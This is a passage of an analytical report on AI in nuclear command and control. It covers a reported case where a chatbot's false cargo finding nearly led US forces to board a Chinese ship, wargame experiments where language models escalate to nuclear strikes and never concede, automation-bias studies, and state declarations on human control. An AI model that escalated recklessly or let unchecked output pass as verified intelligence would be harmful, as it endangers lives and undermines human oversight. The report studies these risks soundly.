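| Pakistan | Autonomous munitions in India's forces | Outside NC3 | Alleged |

A donor should give limited weight to the number of American entries, because the United States holds public budget hearings and its contractors advertise. The same activity in Russia or China might leave no public record.

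### The false report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, September 18, 2026) first reported the most serious known error. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. American forces began preparing to intercept the ship.

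The error started when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. Schuler (2026) recounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up this mistaken finding in the military's usual reporting format, which apparently made it look like ordinary, checked intelligence.

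Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were planning to board the ship, and the other two said military planes were in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post. Officials stopped the operation after they checked the underlying intelligence more closely and found the chatbot's mistake. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

The military has not confirmed any of this. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The public accounts leave out how long the false report circulated and who approved the flights.

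"Almost started a war" is probably too strong. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. That false claim involved no chatbot, so this kind of mistake can happen without AI. The 2026 case was more dangerous in some respects, since the region was already at war and armed Americans were preparing to board. A Chinese crew might have resisted, or a Chinese warship might have come to help.

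AI seems to have made it easier for a weak inference to look like a finished report. Something similar happened in June 1980, when NORAD's test messages looked like real attack warnings. In both cases, people recognized the error by going back to the original data. NORAD fixed its problem by changing the message format. The equivalent for AI would be to mark which statements in a report came from a model and attach the evidence for each, so that an officer can check them before any planes take off.

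The incident is weak evidence of how AI would perform inside NC3. The analyst was using a chatbot to interpret cargo records, while early warning officers watch dedicated sensors and follow rehearsed procedures. A ship also moves slowly enough for someone to reread the intelligence. Finally, a single error can't show how chatbots compare with human analysts, because that requires knowing how many reports each produced and how many were wrong.

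It does show how a mistake outside NC3 could affect decisions inside it. Suppose the boarding had gone ahead, shots had been fired, and China had put some of its missile forces on alert. American officers would then have had reason to think a Chinese attack more likely. If they had overestimated the increase, they would have trusted a false alarm far too much, as in the earlier example of a missile detector, even if the sensors and warning software worked as before. This is the strongest reason to connect the ship to nuclear command, although it depends on several further steps, and leaders could stop the crisis at each one.

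The case also weakens the argument that good intentions are enough. According to Schuler, the Pentagon already had principles requiring its AI to be traceable, reliable and governable. But CNN found that different parts of the military used different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produced. Senior officers knew there was a problem. In June, months before the ship story became public, Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026) quoted Admiral Frank Bradley, whose command employed the analyst, as saying that troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI, though he was talking about lethal force.

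Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general investigate. In their letter, which covers both the ship and the strike on the school in Minab, they also asked whether other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting have gone undisclosed, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). The letter relies on press reports, so it doesn't independently confirm either case.

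The accounts of Minab show how hard it is to attribute such errors. The senators refer to reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated geographic data. But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed humans. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, says the two main failures investigators found were that someone missed an intelligence analyst's note and that systems did not share data with each other. On that account, better software might have prevented the strike. A public list of "AI errors" that included Minab without mentioning this dispute would overstate what anyone knows.

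### How secrecy affects a donor's estimate

A donor would most want to know which programs process warning data, how often those programs are wrong, and whether officers can still see the separate sensor feeds, but governments classify this information. Outside researchers can study published contracts and ask retired officers, but they usually cannot inspect the software or observe an exercise. Public information is a biased sample, because companies advertise systems they hope to sell, commanders like to describe their forces as modern, and embarrassing failures tend to surface only if someone leaks them.

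The lack of evidence therefore means different things in different countries. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a country already uses machine learning to merge its warning data. In a fairly open country, such a system might have a 70 percent chance of leaving some public evidence. If researchers search and find nothing, the donor should lower the estimate to about 23 percent:

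(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 0.23.

In a very secretive country, the chance of public evidence might be 10 percent, so the same fruitless search would lower the estimate only to about 47 percent. These figures are invented and ignore false reports, but they show why a blank entry for China should reassure a donor less than one for the United States.

This uncertainty carries over into the estimated benefit of a grant. In the earlier comparison of launch postures, careless AI added one in 5,000 to the yearly risk of nuclear war for a country that plans for prompt launch. If a donor puts the chance of such careless use at 5 percent, the expected increase is one in 100,000 a year. At 50 percent, it is one in 10,000. Both estimates are defensible on the public evidence, so the value of preventing the problem could differ by a factor of ten, even before accounting for whether a grant would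 work.

Near misses are just as hard to count. If every serious AI error in military intelligence became public, the ship incident would suggest that such errors are rare, but if only one in twenty did, there might have been twenty. A leak four or five months after the event, with no official response, gives little indication of what share becomes public.

Secrecy makes it harder for a grant to help. A researcher might recommend separate sensor displays to a ministry that already has them, or to one that signed a contract for a merged display two years ago. Some people also treat secrecy as a reason to assume the worst, since an undisclosed system could be very dangerous. Donors should allow for both effects, but a large possible danger does not justify funding a project that has no way to reach the people responsible.

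Donors can also pay to reduce the uncertainty. Researchers could track budget documents, contracts and job advertisements over several years, and record separately what each one shows about a system's purpose and its status. This would probably work best in the United States, Britain and France, and worst where the uncertainty is greatest. Only people with access to classified systems can count the serious errors in them. The senators asked for greater public disclosure of what the inspectors general find. Donors would learn more from even an unclassified summary of how many serious errors there were, how far each one got and what stopped it than from another collection of commanders' speeches.

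## What experiments show about AI and escalation

Because so much about nuclear command and control is secret, outsiders have relied heavily on experiments to learn how AI might affect a nuclear crisis. In some, language models play national leaders. In others, people decide whether to follow a machine's advice, or say how they would respond to a nuclear threat that a machine would carry out. None of the experiments below used a real warning system or tested the officers who operate one.

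### Language models as national leaders

Two studies from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because companies have replaced the models they tested. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models run invented countries in a wargame. Most models escalated, suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national security experts in a scenario about a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes both studies. Jacquelyn Schneider, who commented on the false report about the Chinese ship, worked on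 both.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither side could see the other's choice until both had chosen.

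The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Each action had a score that the models could not see. Complete surrender scored −95, a return to the starting positions 0, all-out conventional war 100, and a tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450. A threat to destroy major cities scored 850, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers scored 1,000.

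The models were aggressive by this measure. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450 or more. After one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one. In the table, a game that a model played against itself counts twice toward escalation and not at all toward wins.

| Model | Reached 450 or more | Reached 850 or more | Reached all-out nuclear war | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
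|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Payne attributes a distinct strategic personality to each model, but so few games are weak evidence for this. Even if Claude had a one-in-ten chance of starting an all-out war in each game, it would play 14 games without starting one about 23 percent of the time.

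The figure of 20 games may also slightly overstate nuclear use. A threat to destroy cities scores higher than a tactical strike, so a model that only made the threat would still pass the 450 mark. Payne mentions three occasions when a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

### How the rules shaped the results

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the gap in scores, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. A model that answered an artillery exchange with a tactical nuclear strike therefore gained territory. Both sides' forces suffered, but victory depended on territory, not on how many people survived. Threats against cities also counted for no more than an ordinary nuclear threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which made first use even more valuable.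 The models could not see the scores, but they could see territory change.

Deadlines had the most striking effect. Without one, GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of six games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached 450 in every game and won six of eight. Its median peak score per game rose from 175 to 900. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting can become dangerous in another, so safety tests should vary the time pressure.

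That advice is sensible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from the games without them, and some of these strongly encouraged a nuclear strike. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that defeat would destroy the regime and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges the problem. A cleaner test would run each scenario with and without the deadline.

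The deadline also let a losing model strike on the final turn without facing retaliation, because the game then ended and whoever held more territory won. A real leader who fires just before an ultimatum expires still has to deal with the consequences.

The models may have refused to concede partly because they could not offer a trade in which both sides gave something up, like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis. Their permitted actions included proposing a ceasefire, making a symbolic gesture, pulling back and surrendering. Jensen and colleagues found some evidence that the available options matter. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of multiple-choice questions about arms control, models picked it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

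Two of the three all-out wars resulted from accidents that Payne had built into the game. Once a model chose a nuclear action, it had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that moved it one to three steps up the ladder. The game disclosed the accident only to the side that had it. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a wider campaign of tactical strikes in another, and accidents turned both into attacks on cities. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The accidents illustrate inadvertent escalation well, but Payne set their frequency, so they can't be used to estimate how often real forces would have accidents.

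Peters proposes using AI to forecast an enemy's reactions. In Payne's data, Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's move 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.2 and 51 percent for Gemini. Depending on the model, 6 to 11 percent of forecasts were at least 200 points too low, which could mean predicting a conventional battle when the opponent launches a nuclear strike.

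One of Payne's examples of poor foresight understates Gemini's accuracy. Gemini predicted a nuclear threat on the last turn of a game, and GPT-5.2 did choose one, a final warning, but the accident rule turned it into all-out war. The models were also predicting other models, so these games don't show how well they would predict a Chinese or Russian leader.

### A larger test with far fewer nuclear strikes

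In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI published a test with a very different result. They gave eight models 151 situations, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the model advised a real nuclear-armed country and chose among five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or the use of a nuclear weapon. The researchers asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers across all topics.

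The models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of answers about escalation, and Claude never did. They recommended nuclear threats much more often. The combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models, compared with the 40 percent expected from choosing at random.

Part of the contrast with Payne arises because Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers, while Payne counted whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions in each. If every decision had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 percent of games would include at least one, still far below Payne's 20 out of 21. The rules probably account for much of the remaining difference, because Jensen and colleagues asked a single question with no opponent, no territory to win and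 no next turn.

In their test, the models' choices also varied widely with the country they were advising. In otherwise identical situations, they chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect sound analysis, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But a model could also be repeating a stereotype about North Korea, and the researchers had no expert answers to compare the models' with.

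The wording of the question had a smaller effect. In some versions, the researchers added that the country's survival was at stake and that a large nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the rate of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT and GLM. The rate did not change significantly for the other five models.

Repeating the same question often changed the answer. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, it chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options across the five attempts. The models ran on a setting that leaves some randomness in their answers, and a stricter setting would probably make them more consistent. That would not necessarily make them more cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers.

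A model's restraint in a crisis did not extend to other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it rejected arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven.

These simulations are relevant to the "artificial escalation" that Chaudhry and Klein fear. Payne's games show that two models can push each other toward nuclear use when the rules reward it. But the games leave out the officials who would have to accept the models' advice, so the AI Frontiers complaint that no leader would hand over the decision has some force. Even if a human makes the decision, an AI adviser that gives a different answer when asked again is a problem, because an official who asks only once will not know that the advice is inconsistent.

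### How people use a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment on automation bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds for each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

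The researchers also told some participants that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and others that it was still being trained. Across the full sample, people were more likely to change their answer when they had been told the adviser was well tested. People who knew a little about AI were prone to trust it too much, while those who knew more judged it better.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army educates future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets changed their answers 6.5 percent of the time and the civilians 11.6 percent. The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14 and 23 percent, but in both sets of figures the cadets changed their answers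 a little over half as often as the civilians.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had supposedly been well tested and 4.6 percent when it had not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to them. Neither the adviser's testing nor its type had a significant effect on the young civilians. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the civilians followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, and suggest that military education may be the reason.

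A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the cadets were better at recognizing aircraft. In the practice rounds they got 77 percent right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than chance, and so had good reason to take advice. The surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets knew more about AI.

The cadets' trust in testing is also less reassuring than it seems. In this experiment, the adviser described as "well-tested" was wrong just as often as the other, though the cadets could not have known that. In most jobs it is reasonable to trust a program that has passed extensive tests. In missile warning, however, tests can only simulate an attack, so officers trained to rely on test results would need to know what the tests left out.

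The experiment may also understate automation bias because its advisers were wrong half the time, while a warning program would be right about almost everything it processed on an ordinary day. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Training officers to doubt every output would therefore be a poor remedy for automation bias.

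Of the experiments, this research comes closest to testing the fear that a modern Petrov might accept a false alarm because a program reported it. It shows that some people give up a correct judgment within seconds on a machine's advice. But the subjects were cadets, while experienced warning officers work in teams, have several sources of data and know that attacks are extremely rare. The 9 percent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that such a team would accept a false missile warning.

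### Threats that a machine would carry out

Most warnings about automatic launch concern accidents. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026, *International Organization*) tested whether a government could also benefit from it. A nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite disaster. But a computer can be set to launch regardless of the consequences. A leader who hands it the decision is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel, so that the other driver has to swerve.

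In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European country if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, and others read that an AI system would launch automatically as soon as it detected a NATO attack. All participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. They then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked in this way, and said whether Britain should take part in the attack.

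The researchers surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023. They surveyed about 1,060 more in February 2024, this time without stating explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In October 2024 they put both versions of the threat to 117 members of parliament. The results for the second public survey and for the members of parliament come from an earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*.

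| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant change (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to cross Putin's line | Significantly lower | No significant change | About 9 points lower |

In 2023, 20 percent of the public strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when it was not. Support for crossing it was still between 42 and 47 percent.

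The members of parliament are the more interesting group because they are closer to the people who would decide. On balance, automation made about ten of the 117 unwilling to cross the line, although as a group they did not think a nuclear attack was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. In a later article for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that automated threats were more credible, without separating the public from the politicians, but the earlier paper does not support that claim for the politicians.

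Judging by these results, Russia would also lose little by automating its threat. In 2023, an automated threat did not make the public significantly more afraid of Russia or more supportive of military spending than an ordinary nuclear threat did. The public did think an accidental launch was 13 points more likely under the automated threat, but the estimates from members of parliament did not differ significantly between the two.

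A threat that works can still make nuclear war more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NATO has a 50 percent chance of crossing Russia's red line if Putin decides whether to launch, and that he would then launch one time in ten. The chance of nuclear use is 5 percent. If automating the decision lowers the chance that NATO crosses the line to 41 percent, but the automated system would launch nine times in ten, the chance of nuclear use rises to 37 percent. Russia would deter NATO more often, but at a much greater risk to everyone, including itself.

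The experiment concerns a deliberate choice to give up human control, so it is relevant to proposals for a dead hand but not to AI that sorts sensor data. The scenario also made the threat more believable than it would be in practice, where intelligence agencies might be unable to confirm that such a system existed or was switched on, and a leader might hesitate to hand over so much power. The members of parliament surveyed faced no pressure from allies and had no time to change their minds. The study shows only that an aggressive government might be tempted to automate.

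### Playing a president and summarizing sensor data

In the simulated crises, a model playing a president chooses an action, and researchers judge whether it is too aggressive. That is very different from summarizing sensor data in a warning system, where the model reports what the sensors detected and someone can check the report against the data. People who worry about AI in warning systems sometimes cite the simulations despite this difference.

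The Soviet false alarm of 1983 illustrates the difference between making a decision and summarizing the evidence for it. A model playing the Soviet leader would read that five American missiles were on their way and decide whether to fire. A model summarizing the warning data would receive the satellite detections and, some minutes later, radar data showing no missiles. If it wrote that five missiles were approaching and left out the radar data, it would have made a dangerous mistake without recommending anything. A model might be reckless in the first role and accurate in the second, or the other way around. The chatbot in the case of the Chinese ship misidentified a cargo, a failure of accuracy that no test of aggressiveness would have caught.

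Payne's results have no bearing on a program that only classifies heat signatures, since it has no military options to choose from.

The simulations are more useful for judging decision-support tools. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that readily suggest nuclear threats could help make such threats seem normal. A military system's own instructions, documents and software could each change its answers, so they recommend testing the finished system and not just the model.

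To test AI summaries, researchers could give models data from past false alarms and from invented cases in which one sensor contradicts another, then count how often the summaries omit the contradiction. They could then show good and bad summaries to trained officers and see who asks for the original data. This would test model behavior and human response together, which existing experiments study separately.

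### Agreements and conflicts

Payne and Jensen's team both found that models threaten nuclear war much more readily than they start one. Their results on pressure differ. Deadlines in Payne's game coincided with a complete change in GPT-5.2's behavior, while adding sentences about national survival to Jensen's test moved the answers by a few points at most for nearly every model. The likely reason is that a deadline changed what a model stood to gain or lose in the game, whereas the added sentences had no consequences. A test that uses only alarming sentences is not enough to conclude that pressure does not affect a model's behavior.

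The findings on trust in machines also seem to conflict. The British public thought an automated launch system more prone to accidents, yet the young civilians in the aircraft experiment took advice from an AI about as readily as from a human. The cadets worried more than the civilians about the dangers of AI and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people, but they too treated the two advisers alike. People's general views of AI may be a poor guide to what they do when a program gives them an answer and they have a few seconds to respond.

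The experiments disagree most about how the target of a nuclear threat reacts. Payne's models de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves. British respondents in the 2023 survey became more cautious, with support for crossing Putin's line falling from 54 percent after a vague warning to 45 percent after an explicit nuclear threat. The comparison is rough because Payne's rules penalized backing down and the survey had no such penalty. But if models are less likely than people to back down, a planner who used them to predict a human government's response would overestimate its resistance. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving several models the Estonia scenario and comparing their answers with those of the 117 members of parliament.

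## Government declarations on human control of launch decisions

The United States, Britain, France, China and India have all said publicly that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. No treaty binds them to this, and their statements differ in scope. Some apply to the warnings and advice that reach a leader, where a person may trust a machine too much, while others apply only to the final decision, which very few people want to give to a machine in any case.

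### What governments promised between 2022 and 2025

In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised that people would stay involved in every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment to warning and advice. But officials can choose which actions to call critical, and they might leave out a program that filters satellite data. The review is a policy document, not a law, so a later president can replace it without asking Congress.

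In its June 2022 defense AI strategy, Britain promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems. The promise did not address how decision-makers get their information. In a joint paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference that August, Britain, France and the United States went further, promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. This was a political commitment that no court could enforce. The UN General Assembly later quoted the wording in its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), but attributed the policy only to France and Britain.

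On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed no agreement, and each government published its own summary of the meeting. China had not joined the 2022 paper but did join this statement, which left out the paper's language about informing a decision. Either government could therefore keep to the statement even if AI produced everything its leader read before deciding.

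A month later, Congress put a statement of policy into the US defense act for fiscal 2025 that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The act mentions the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The statement is more durable than the 2022 review because a president cannot cancel an act of Congress alone. But it includes no penalty, spending ban or duty to report, and because "execution" comes after the president's decision, the provision barely covers warning, which comes before it. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and several members of the House had proposed a stronger law that would have banned using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon through an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but that Congress ended without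 passing it.

The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, on December 1, 2025. Mexico led the work, and the UN General Assembly's record of the draft lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. The resolution has four operative paragraphs:

- The Assembly "demands" that countries maintain human control and oversight of NC3, whether or not a given system contains AI.
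- It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". They should also report on how they carry out the policies, but voluntarily and only as far as national security allows.
- It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
- It put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session, which began in September 2026.

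Despite the word "demands", the resolution is not legally binding, as analysts at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, point out. It is also not entirely clear which states the second paragraph addresses. In UN documents, "nuclear-weapon States" usually means the five recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could argue that the call to publish does not apply to them.

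| Text | Governments | What people must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, June 2022 | Britain | Nuclear weapons, at the political level | National policy |
| Joint paper, August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision | Political commitment |
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | United States | Actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision | National policy |
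| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment |
| Defense act, December 2024 | United States | Carrying out a decision | Law, with no penalty |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 countries, none with nuclear weapons | All of NC3 | Recommendation |

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six of the nine nuclear-armed states. The other three nuclear-armed states abstained.

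| Country | Vote | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text did not reflect the benefits AI could have for NC3 |
| Russia | Against | Premature, with no agreed definitions |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None recorded |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers |
| India | Abstained | Needs more discussion, and AI could improve NC3 |
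| Pakistan | Abstained | Too narrow, and ignores differences between countries |

Russia gave its reasons before the vote, in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate said that countries should not separate AI in nuclear command from the wider strategic balance, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in any discussion. He also said that any commitment would be open to many interpretations because there was no shared definition of AI or of human control. This last complaint is fair, but it is an odd reason to vote against a resolution that calls for the "common understandings" Russia considers missing.

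The United States, Britain and France said in a joint explanation that they could not support a text that left out AI's potential benefits for NC3, RSIS reports. The Assembly mentioned benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification. Some supporters had the same criticism. Australia wanted more balance, and Switzerland thought the text could have better explained how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

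India told the committee that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons. It abstained because it considered the key concepts unsettled and did not want to stigmatize a whole technology. Pakistan, in RSIS's account, objected that the resolution ignored nuclear risks from AI outside NC3. This objection resembles the argument that the most dangerous errors will begin in intelligence work or conventional war. Pakistan also said that countries differ in how they manage nuclear command and how much they disclose about it.

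Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists no explanation of vote from Israel or North Korea. North Korea would have trouble reconciling the resolution with its 2022 law on automatic nuclear strikes.

The votes are weaker evidence of governments' positions on human control than they appear to be. The United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep people involved in informing a launch decision, which is more than the Lima statement requires. They also routinely oppose many nuclear resolutions. RSIS thinks the nuclear powers voted as they did to prevent the expectations about their behavior that even a non-binding resolution can create. The vote on the fourth paragraph supports this view, since eight countries opposed merely putting the subject on the next year's agenda.

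The United States may have had a broader objection to resolution 80/23 than Britain and France did. In the same session, it voted against a resolution on military AI in general, after supporting a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's warning about "creating a global governance regime" for a critical technology. Britain and France did not oppose the general resolution, so their objection to 80/23 seems to concern nuclear weapons specifically.

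Many of America's allies were apparently reluctant to vote against human control, even if they would not vote for it over the objections of the countries that protect them. Only nine countries opposed 80/23, and none was a non-nuclear member of NATO. In the same session, a resolution on "Reducing nuclear danger" received 117 votes in favor, almost the same as 80/23, but 50 countries voted against it.

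Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition during the negotiations in order to win wider support, and that the nuclear powers had still not backed it. If Egypt is right, sponsors cannot count on winning the nuclear powers' votes by weakening the next text further.

### What happened in 2026

All five recognized nuclear powers belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its 2026 review conference was an obvious place for them to repeat or extend their promises. The conference ended without an agreed outcome and failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

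Diplomats met in Geneva from June 15 to 17 to discuss military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes this as the first such gathering under UN auspices. It was an informal exchange of views on every military use of AI, so nuclear command was only part of the subject. The General Assembly arranged it through the general resolution on military AI that the United States and Russia opposed.

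On December 4, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright, called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. They were meeting in New York for the treaty's first review conference, which all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Speakers at a forum connected with the conference warned that AI in defense systems could leave leaders with less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis, Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*.

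The December declaration mentions early warning systems as well as command, control and communications. Resolution 80/23 does not explicitly mention early warning systems, though its wording could include them. Mentioning them is an improvement because false alarms start there. But the countries that agreed to the declaration have no nuclear weapons, so it commits them to nothing new and places no new limits on the nuclear-armed states. It does add to the political pressure on those states, and 46 other countries attended as observers, which suggests some interest beyond the treaty's members.

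Kimball's judgment that the nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on human control therefore still fits the public record. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, attributes the limits of resolution 80/23 to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between countries with and without nuclear weapons. The events of 2026 are consistent with that explanation, as the countries that most wanted rules kept meeting while those that would have to follow them stayed away or could not agree.

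### What counts as human control

"Human control" could mean that a person has to carry out the launch, for example by turning a key. It could mean that an authorized leader decides at the time, knowing the situation and able to refuse. Or it could mean that people also check the information behind the decision. All three readings are reasonable, and the same system could meet one but not another.

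| System | A person carries out the launch | A leader decides at the time | People check the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter, with officers in the bunker | Probably | No | Unclear |
| An American dead hand, as Lowther and McGiffin propose | No | No | No |
| A president who relies entirely on AI assessments | Yes | Yes | No |
| A president whose staff compare the assessment with the sensors | Yes | Yes | Yes |

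It is hard to say whether Perimeter kept humans in control of launch decisions. Soviet leaders would have authorized it before they died, and officers might have had to take the last step. A Russian official could call that human control from start to finish, but a critic could say that nobody with political authority would have been alive to decide.

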